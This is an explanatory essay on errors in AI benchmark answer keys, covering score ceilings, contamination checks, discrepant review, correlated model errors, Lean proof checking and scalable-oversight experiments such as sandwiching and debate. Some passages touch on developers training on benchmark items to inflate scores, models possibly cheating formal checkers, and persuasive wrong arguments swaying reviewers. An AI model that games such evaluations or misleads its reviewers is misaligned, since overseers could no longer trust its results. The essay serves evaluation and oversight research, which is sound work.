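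A high score also limits how many of the key's answers can be wrong. Since *a* is at most 1, *e* is at most (1 − *S*)/(1 − *m*). If a model matches faulty keys no more often than a guesser would, a score of 96.3% means that at most 4.9% of the questions, or about ten, are faulty. This limit no longer holds if the model is good at predicting the authors' mistakes or has seen the key.

### Do errors cost only the top of the range?

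David Rein, who led GPQA, thinks people worry too much about mistakes in benchmarks. He expects up to about a third of the questions in the original, unfiltered collection to contain mistakes, and he still considers such a collection useful.

Rein's argument starts from the rate at which experts agreed with the key, which was 74% on the unfiltered collection after allowing for mistakes the experts admitted. If a model improves from, say, 40% to 70%, we can conclude that it has become better at answering hard science questions, assuming that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the faulty keys. Above 74%, we can no longer conclude this, because the remaining questions probably contain mistakes. Rein would therefore treat the agreement rate as an estimate of the ceiling and compare models only below it.

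Rein adds that scores above the ceiling can still be informative. Some mistakes are predictable, such as common misconceptions and obvious typing errors, so a model that keeps improving past the ceiling is getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. He considers this a useful skill in itself. The ceiling for Diamond is between 74% and 100%. He guesses that it is near the top of that range, because two experts will rarely reach the writer's answer for the wrong reasons. He calls this an intuition, and the only way he can think of to check it is for the writers and validators to discuss every question together.

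He also cares more about validity than about a clean key. Developers can get very high agreement by collecting questions from the internet or generating them with a model, but the resulting test often doesn't measure what they wanted it to.

GPQA's history mostly supports him. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, says the benchmark became saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its release. For those two years, the differences between models were much larger than the key's errors could have produced.

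The score equation also supports Rein, as long as every model has the same *m*. Errors then shrink the gap between two models to 1 − *e* times its original size and leave their order unchanged. But if the models differ in *m*, the order can change well below the ceiling. Suppose 10% of the keys are faulty. Model A answers 92% of the sound items correctly and matches 5% of the faulty keys, while model B answers 90% and matches 30%. A scores 83.3% and B scores 84.0%, so the less accurate model ranks higher. This can realistically happen when the faulty keys contain a common misconception that the better model no longer repeats. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath left the order of the models much the same, which suggests that reversals between leading models are uncommon.

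A bigger difficulty with Rein's advice is that developers may not know where the ceiling is. Epoch AI's early estimate that 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors implied a ceiling of about 95%. In June 2026, the correction found errors in 42%, which implies a ceiling as low as 58%, although some faulty problems may have had keys a model could match.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* tried to estimate how much of the benchmark AI could solve with many attempts. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Faulty problems probably explain a good part of this plateau, which looked like the limit of the models' mathematical ability. In Tiers 1–3, 43% of the original problems turned out to have errors, so only 57% were free of them. The exact match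 with the share solved must be a coincidence, since some sound problems were surely too hard for the models of 2025.

Errors also matter when a score threshold triggers action. AI companies use evaluations to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. If no model could pass the broken tasks in such a benchmark, scores could not rise above about 70%, and a company that planned to add safeguards at 75% would never add them.

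### When people blame the key too readily

People who know that a key has errors may blame it for every point a model loses. By early 2025, many developers had stopped reporting results on older benchmarks because models scored about 95% and the rest seemed to be noise. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) tested this belief by cleaning samples from fifteen of these benchmarks.

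The MIT team gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One removed problem has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. The team did not recheck the questions on which every model matched the key, so they treated their error counts as minimums.

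| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school maths) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd WSC (pronouns) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model errors came from faulty questions or keys. But nearly every model still made mistakes on nearly every cleaned benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. When the team wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. A developer who dismissed the last 5% as noise would not have found this.

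The models in the study are nearly two years old, and today's are much better at arithmetic. But the study is still a reason to check each of GPT-6 Astra's remaining misses on GPQA Diamond, about seven questions, before attributing it to an error in the key. Checkers can also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their answers with those of an earlier correction project and found one disagreement, in which an expert on the earlier project had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

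### Predicted mistakes and leaked answers

A model can also match a wrong key because the key was in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train on questions and answers that resemble the benchmark's, and some deliberately include its items to raise the model's score.

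Errors in an answer key could help to detect memorisation. Examiners who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because two students who give the same right answers may both have studied. Similarly, a model that has memorised the key will match its wrong entries as well as its right ones.

Whether we can distinguish memory from the skill at predicting mistakes that Rein describes depends on the kind of mistake. A model might work out that an author forgot a condition and give the answer that follows from the omission. It can't work out that someone accidentally recorded option B instead of C. Suppose reviewers find ten multiple-choice items with slips of this kind. A model that knows the subject should match almost none of the ten wrong keys, and even a model that guessed would match six or more only about 2% of the time. A model that matched eight would almost certainly have seen the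 answers. With typed answers, a single match could be enough, since nobody arrives at a mistyped twelve-digit number by chance. Diamond may have too few such slips for this test, because two experts tried every question and would have noticed most of them.

A more direct check compares a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer couldn't have seen. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original FrontierMath Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these and 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the check rules out only a large leak.

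### What 198 questions, or 41, can show

The model would have scored slightly differently on another set of 198 questions like those in GPQA. The standard error measures how much the score would vary from set to set, and for *n* questions it is √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*n*), where *S* is the score. For a score of 96.3% on 198 questions, it is about 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% range for the model's score on questions like these runs from about 93% to 98%. Epoch AI calculated standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points for models released between 2023 and 2025. Those models scored lower, and the standard error grows as the score falls toward 50%.

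This uncertainty doesn't explain how a model could beat the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the faulty keys among these particular 198 questions. But it does make small leads meaningless. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% with one reasoning-time setting and 96.1% with another, a difference of less than half a question. OpenAI reports each model's best score across settings, which slightly favours lucky runs.

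FrontierMath Tier 4 is much smaller, with 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% therefore means that it solved 40 of the 41 private problems, and the 95% range runs from about 87% to nearly 100%. Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% corresponds to 36 problems. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved the same 36 problems and four more, two equally good models would produce a result that lopsided about one time in eight. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* likewise described GPT-5 Pro's lead over a rival, one problem out of 48, as not statistically significant.

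The 40 matches are better evidence about the key. Most answers to these problems are hard to match by chance, so *m* should be close to zero. Unless the model has seen the answers or shares the authors' mistakes, no more than one of the 41 keys can be wrong. But AI models helped find the errors that Epoch AI corrected in June, so the keys and the models' answers are not fully independent.

### Better than which humans?

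The 96% that models score on GPQA and the 65% that experts scored come from different sets of questions, although people often cite the two figures to call models superhuman. Artificial Analysis gives the 65% next to its Diamond results, but Rein reports it for the unfiltered collection, including the questions he expects to contain mistakes.

The experts who checked the Diamond questions averaged 81.3% on them, according to the benchmark collector LabIndex. This figure is too high because their answers decided which questions were included. If any expert has a 65% chance of matching the key on each of 1,000 questions, two experts will both match it on about 423, and exactly one will on about 455. If the developers keep all of the 423 and 55% of the 455, the two experts will average 81% on the questions kept, but a third expert will still score only 65%. The people with doctorates whom OpenAI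 recruited to answer the Diamond questions in 2024 scored 69.7%, which is much closer to the third expert's score.

All these figures are averages for experts working in their own field. Skilled non-experts, many of them experts in one of the other sciences, scored 34% even with web access. A chemist taking a test split equally between chemistry, physics and biology might therefore score about 44%. No person could match a leading model across all three sciences, but the best specialist in, say, organic chemistry may still match it in that field, since we can't tell from an average of 65% how the best person did.

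The experts also had limited time, since the developers planned for about 15 minutes per check. We don't know how much an expert would improve with a whole afternoon for each question. A fair comparison is hardly possible on FrontierMath, because Epoch AI says that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. At one week per problem, a mathematician would need over nine months for the 41 private problems, most of which would be outside their field.

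The author of a question always scores 100% on it, so no score on GPQA can show that a model knows more than the people who wrote the questions. Showing that requires tasks that experts haven't already solved. OpenAI published a proof, developed with GPT-6 Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this figure to 240. Anyone with the training can check the proof without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a benchmark of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. This low score is better evidence of superhuman ability than 96% on GPQA, because no human had solved these problems.

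Developers may have to accept this kind of benchmark. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Burnham argues that a new reasoning benchmark can't be text-only, short and easy to grade all at once if human experts are still to beat AI on it.

### When a new medical test beats the old one

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They usually compare it with a reference standard, the best test already available, and count every disagreement as an error in the new test.

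Suppose 100 of 200 patients have malaria. An expert with a microscope misses 20 of the infected patients and wrongly reports parasites in 5 of the healthy ones. A new DNA test is right about all 200. If researchers treat the microscope results as the truth, the DNA test will appear to detect only 80 of 85 infections, a sensitivity of 94%, and to clear only 95 of 115 healthy patients, a specificity of 83%. The 20 infections the expert missed count as the DNA test's false alarms. A second expert who made the same mistakes as the first would score 100% on both measures.

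*Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that researchers who ignore the reference's errors can underestimate a new test's accuracy in this way. Microscopy is the usual reference for malaria, but an individual microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown.

If researchers do know the reference's error rates, they can correct for them. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three formulas for this, all of which assume that the two tests err independently. For a benchmark, we can solve the score equation for the model's accuracy on sound items:

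*a* = (*S* − *em*) / (1 − *e*)

With a score of 96.3%, a key error rate of 8% and an *m* of 25%, this gives an accuracy of 102.5%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so at least one of the assumed figures must be wrong.

### Comparing two imperfect tests

Researchers can sometimes estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who is ill. The simplest case is a pair of tests that never give false positives. Suppose that among 1,000 people, test A detected 270 infections, test B detected 240, and 216 people tested positive on both. Everyone who tested positive on B is infected, and A detected 216 of those 240, so A's sensitivity is 90%. By the same reasoning, B's is 216/270, or 80%. The total number of infections is 270/0.9, or 300, including six that both tests missed.

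This works only if the tests miss different people. If another 100 people have infections too light for either test to detect, the counts and the calculated sensitivities won't change, but the true sensitivities will be 67.5% and 60%.

Most tests do give false alarms, so the calculation needs more data. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that researchers can get it by giving both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses their model. If a share *p* of a population is infected, the share that tests positive on both tests is

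Se₁Se₂*p* + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − *p*)

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The first term is the share of animals that are infected and test positive on both tests, and the second is the share that are healthy but test positive on both. Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of results. Each population supplies three independent figures, because its four shares must add up to 100%. One population gives three equations for five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and an infection rate), which is too few. A second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own infection rate, making six of each. With three tests, one population is enough, as *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* explains. The anthropologists' method for recovering a lost answer key also needed at least three people.

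A benchmark developer could use the same statistical model to estimate a key error rate, with items in place of cattle and faulty keys in place of the disease. A panel of experts and an AI model could each review the keys of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and the developer would count how often both, one or neither objected.

The statistical model's assumptions are harder to meet here than on a farm. Each reviewer would have to be as good at spotting faults in one benchmark as in the other, although the subjects and types of error differ. On any item, the experts' mistakes would also have to be independent of the AI model's, which is doubtful because the AI model was trained on papers and textbooks that the experts wrote or studied. If both overlook the same faults, the estimated error rate will be too low, just as the light infections went uncounted.

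Statisticians can allow for shared mistakes, but the results depend on how they assume the mistakes are related. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, studied new tests for *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. They warned that different assumptions of this kind can lead to inconsistent estimates of the tests' accuracy.

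*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out that the tests must also detect the same condition. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam would not meet this requirement, because FutureHouse looked for answers that published papers contradict, while Zhai and colleagues also counted items whose only fault was in the author's solution. A statistical model that combined the two audits would estimate the frequency of a fault that neither team had defined.

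## Can AI models and proof checkers correct the key?

AI models can find errors in answer keys that expert reviewers have missed. Epoch AI had estimated from human rechecks that FrontierMath's error rate was about 5%, but the AI-assisted review of 2026 found errors in 42% of the problems. One likely reason is that human reviewers with limited time follow the author's solution, while a model can attempt every problem from scratch several times before its answers are compared with the key.

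A review that checks only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key will miss any error the model shares with the question's author.

### Checking only the disagreements

One-sided review means rechecking only the items on which a test-taker and the key disagree. In medical testing, the same procedure is called discrepant analysis. A laboratory runs a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, and runs a third test only where the first two disagree (Lipman and Astles, 1998, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*).

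In the 1990s many researchers used this method to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia. The older test, bacterial culture, missed many infections, so a positive DNA result was often right even when the culture was negative. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the method makes the new test look more accurate than it is, even if the third test is perfect. The epidemiologist William Miller made a similar criticism in 1998.

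An invented benchmark shows why a perfect third test doesn't help. It has 1,000 items, 100 of them miskeyed, and reviewers who make no mistakes examine every disagreement between the key and a model:

| Items | Model's answer | Number | Points before review | Points after review | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 810 | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Sound | Wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
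| Miskeyed | Correct | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Miskeyed | The wrong answer in the key | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Miskeyed | Another wrong answer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 83% | 89% | 87% |

The reviewers examine the 170 disagreements between the model and the key, and repair 80 of the 100 wrong keys. They never see the other 20, because the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The model's score is therefore two points too high. Reviewing the disagreements more carefully would not lower it, because a review limited to them can only add points.

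Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that treating the culture as the truth was misleading too. The example supports them, since the score was four points too low before the review and two points too high after it. The review brings the score closer to the truth whenever the model corrects more than twice as many wrong keys as it matches. But if the model had corrected 45 wrong keys and matched 35, the score before the review would have been 84.5%, the true accuracy 85.5%, and the reviewed score still 89%. The developer can count the corrected keys but not the matched ones, and so can't tell from the disagreements alone whether the review helped.

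One-sided review can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model, like the first, is right on 810 sound items and 60 miskeyed ones, but its 60 include the 20 that the reviewers never saw. Both models have a true accuracy of 87%, but on the repaired key the first scores 89% and the second scores 85%. A company that cleans a benchmark using only its own model's disagreements with the key would unintentionally give that model an advantage.

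*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased, but medical researchers still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 disagreements and couldn't resolve 34 of them. They then reported that the new test's agreement with the comparison tests on positive specimens had risen to 95.3%.

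*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* took a more careful approach. A third test supported the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the paper did not reclassify any results. The third test was used only on disagreements, and it could also be wrong.

A better design is to test everything, as *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* did for chlamydia and gonorrhoea. It ran four tests on every specimen and judged each test against the majority of the other three, so no test helped confirm its own result. But all four tests detect the bacteria's genetic material, so they may share some mistakes.

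### When a wrong argument persuades the reviewer

Reviewers make mistakes, and a fluent argument from a model can make them more likely to err in the model's favour. A model can write pages of confident derivation, while the recorded solution may be a few lines by an author who has moved on to other work. People can also give in to pressure from test-takers, as India's exam body did when it accepted a wrong physics answer.

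In the 1,000-item example, the model is wrong in 110 of the 170 disagreements. If the reviewers accept its arguments in 30% of those cases, they will put wrong keys on 27 sound items and replace one wrong key with another on six miskeyed items. The number of wrong keys still falls from 100 to 53, but the model's score rises to 92.3%, more than five points above its true accuracy.

The review makes the model's score less accurate, even though it makes the key more accurate, because all 53 remaining wrong keys match the model's answers. Before the review, wrong keys lowered the score by 60 points and raised it by 20, whereas now they only raise it.

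### Different models, the same mistakes

A developer could ask a second AI model to settle the disagreements, but this helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

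Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their similarity measure adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree by chance.

Wrong keys could explain part of this trend. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of them miskeyed, and models make mistakes independently. If two models each know the true answer half the time, they will agree on about 35% of the questions that both appear to get wrong. If they each know it 95% of the time, they will agree on about 91%, because most of those questions are miskeyed ones that both models answered correctly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident wrong answers on GPQA, and listed flawed items as one possible reason. The study covered only 46 questions.

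But faulty keys can't explain all of the models' agreement on errors. Kim and colleagues also studied 349 models on a harder set of questions, where this agreement averaged 42% instead of the 13% expected by chance. Many of those models were weak and made far more mistakes than the key is likely to contain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

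Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The key was the majority view of 100 people per item, so a single person's slip could not have produced a wrong key. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

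*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. The shortfall partly reflects the choice of items, since Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree about, and on those a minority reading may be reasonable.

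A vote also can't recover an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition math problems, and all of them missed the same 17. Chen treats these as shared failures, but a wrong key or a faulty grading program would produce the same result, and an earlier version of Chen's grader had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Someone who knows the mathematics would have to read the 17 problems to find out why every model missed them.

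Chen also gave models 79 GPQA Diamond questions with the answer options removed, much like the medical examiners' practice of covering the options. At least one model had matched the key on each question when the options were shown, but no model matched it on ten of them without the options. Those ten questions would be a good place for human experts to start. Some may be very hard, but others may have a keyed answer that doesn't follow from the question alone.

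#### Would a referee from another company help?

Choosing a referee from a different developer seems a natural precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

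Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%, so a more accurate referee helps more than a slightly more independent one.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

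In the 1,000-item example, suppose the developer changes a key whenever a second model independently gives the same answer as the first. The second model matches 54 of the first model's 60 true answers. On the 110 items where the first model is wrong, the second is wrong 40% of the time and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases, which adds about 26 wrong keys. About a third of the 80 new keys would be wrong.

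A model that grades answers without a key also tends to favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B to judge free-text answers, and it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama model had scored higher, by 51% to 41%, on multiple-choice versions of the questions graded with a proper key. A key written by a model gives no credit for correct answers to questions that the model itself gets wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for others, the scores were generally too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones.

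### Hiding the key and sampling the agreements

Reviewers are easier to trust if they don't know which answer is the key and which is the model's, because they then can't defer to either. The developer can show them the two answers in random order, each with an argument of similar length and style, ideally after they have solved the item themselves. A skilful wrong argument may still persuade them.

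Blind review is already possible for difficult mathematics. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, four AI systems attempted ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three per submission. This process is expensive because referees have to repeat it for every new AI system.

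The developer should also review a random sample of the items on which the model and the key agree. If reviewers check 100 of the 830 agreements in the example and find two shared errors, they can estimate about 17 in all and lower the score from 89% to about 87.3%. The estimate is rough, because two errors in 100 are compatible with a corrected score anywhere from about 83% to 89%. Checking 400 agreements and finding ten errors would narrow the range to about 85% to 88%.

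Checking only the agreements most likely to be wrong would take less work, but nobody can yet identify these reliably. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector for shared errors. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar data but only 64% to 66% on new datasets, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Gorbett and colleagues show that logical checks can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they must share at least one error. But the check misses their errors if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent.

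### Proofs that a computer can check

Some questions don't need a recorded answer. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, presents its 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Because a model might try to cheat, the developers pass each submission to Comparator, a checker that runs in isolation from the model. It confirms that the theorem is identical to the developers' copy, rejects any proof that relies on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

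GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures in the official run, a score of 3%. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it settled five in total, though all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had settled 17, according to Epoch AI. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

One of the five shows the advantage of having no key. Erdős asked how small the largest of *n* positive whole numbers can be if no two groups of them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on work, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured in about 1931 that the largest number is never below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction. If the benchmark had used Erdős's conjecture as the key, it would have marked this proof wrong.

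Someone still has to certify that the Lean statement means what the mathematicians intended. Some of Lean's conventions can mislead people. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another must give a natural number, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "(*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers" looks obviously true, but it is false in Lean, since (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5. If a similar mistake got into the Lean version of a famous conjecture, a model could disprove that version in one line. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on the real conjecture.

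The original question can also be ambiguous. An earlier AI system disproved part of Erdős problem 741 under one definition of "density" and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. When a problem for FrontierMath Erdős contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit.

Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. The benchmark's developers used an automatic system to translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each one. Because all 68 are public, any mathematician who knows Lean can check them, which outsiders can't do with the private problems in FrontierMath's original tiers. A second expert could translate each Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, then compare the two.

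A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. Low scores on formal proofs may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

### Programs that test a solution

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had searched for such a grid for decades, but a program can check a proposed one in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

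Each problem has its own checking program, or verifier. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the developers test verifiers on variants of the problem with known solutions and have people and AI models review the code. A mathematician confirms each AI solution before it counts in the headline results.

The verifiers can still fail. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Other verifiers provide only strong numerical evidence that a solution works in general. A verifier also can't credit a model for proving that no solution exists, and Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty because a model can prove the negation.

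AI has solved some of these problems, but credit is hard to assign. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson posed in 2019 but could not prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it was not notable enough. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution to the order-668 problem, crediting three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally counted the problem as solved by AI, then in September introduced a separate label for problems that people and AI solve together.

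In commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom describes verifiable constructions and formal conjectures as complementary ways to measure progress. Verifiers suit questions that ask for an object, such as a grid or a graph. Lean can also check proofs of general statements, but neither method can check empirical claims, such as whether a drug works.

### Waiting for the experiment

In the empirical sciences, an experiment can replace the key, so the experts who set a question don't have to predict its answer. The result must still be unpublished when the model answers. The CASP competition has tested predictions of protein structure this way since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, and competitors submit their predictions before the results come out.

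Checking answers by experiment works well for CASP because laboratories were going to measure the structures anyway. A benchmark developer who has to commission experiments pays much more. Checking whether a proposed reaction produces the intended compound might take a chemist several days, and checking whether a treatment prevents disease could take years. Models matched most of GPQA's key within two years of its release, so a five-year experiment might settle a question long after the benchmark has stopped being useful. Developers could instead run experiments on a small random sample of items to estimate the whole key's error rate.

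Experiments can also be wrong. A contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument would give the benchmark a wrong key that looks authoritative, so a second laboratory should repeat important results, preferably with a different method. The experiment also has to answer the question as written. If the question is whether a drug prevents heart attacks and the trial measures only cholesterol, the trial doesn't settle the answer.

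Later events can serve as answer keys for forecasts, but one outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. To show with reasonable confidence that a model is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions rather than 70%, a developer would need about 300 independent outcomes. Someone also has to define the event in advance. A question about whether two countries will agree to a ceasefire by June needs a rule for whether a truce on only part of the border counts. Otherwise, the developer will have to ask experts to settle the answer after all.

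## What do uncertain keys mean for claims about scalable oversight?

Tests of scalable oversight measure how often a judge's answers match the answer key when a more capable AI system helps the judge, so errors in the key distort the estimate of how well the method works.

### Sandwiching

Researchers call the standard design "sandwiching" because the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who judge at the end how well the non-experts did.

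Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version. It replaced the experts with the recorded answers of two existing benchmarks. MMLU collects exam questions from many subjects. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question. On MMLU, participants scored 57% alone and 75% when they could chat with a model that scored at most 66% by itself. On QuALITY, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored at most 67% by itself.

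Each human figure comes from four people who answered 100 questions. From each group of five, Bowman and colleagues left out one person who did better alone than the model. They also showed participants the keyed answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a model on questions without known answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain may have come simply from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This strategy fails once the model knows everything the person knows. In a new experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions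 so that the model was right on exactly three out of four. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

GPQA's developers built their benchmark for scalable oversight experiments. One of them, Bowman, describes the aim of this research in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as helping people supervise AI models in "domains that humans don't fully understand". The wide gap between the scores of GPQA's experts and its skilled non-experts leaves room for a model that scores between them. The best models did so in 2023, but today's leading models outscore both groups. Researchers can still use older models or move to harder questions whose keys are less certain.

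### Debate in 2024

Researchers often compare debate, in which two AI models argue before a weaker judge, with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single model that argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested both methods on questions about stories from QuALITY. The debaters and consultants could read the story and the judges couldn't, but software checked whether each quotation came from the text.

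| Judge's help | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The AI judge's accuracy also rose when the debaters became more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

The answer key in this experiment was unusually sound because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had called unambiguous and had answered in agreement with the key. But the judges' ignorance was artificial, since they could have found most of the answers by reading the story.

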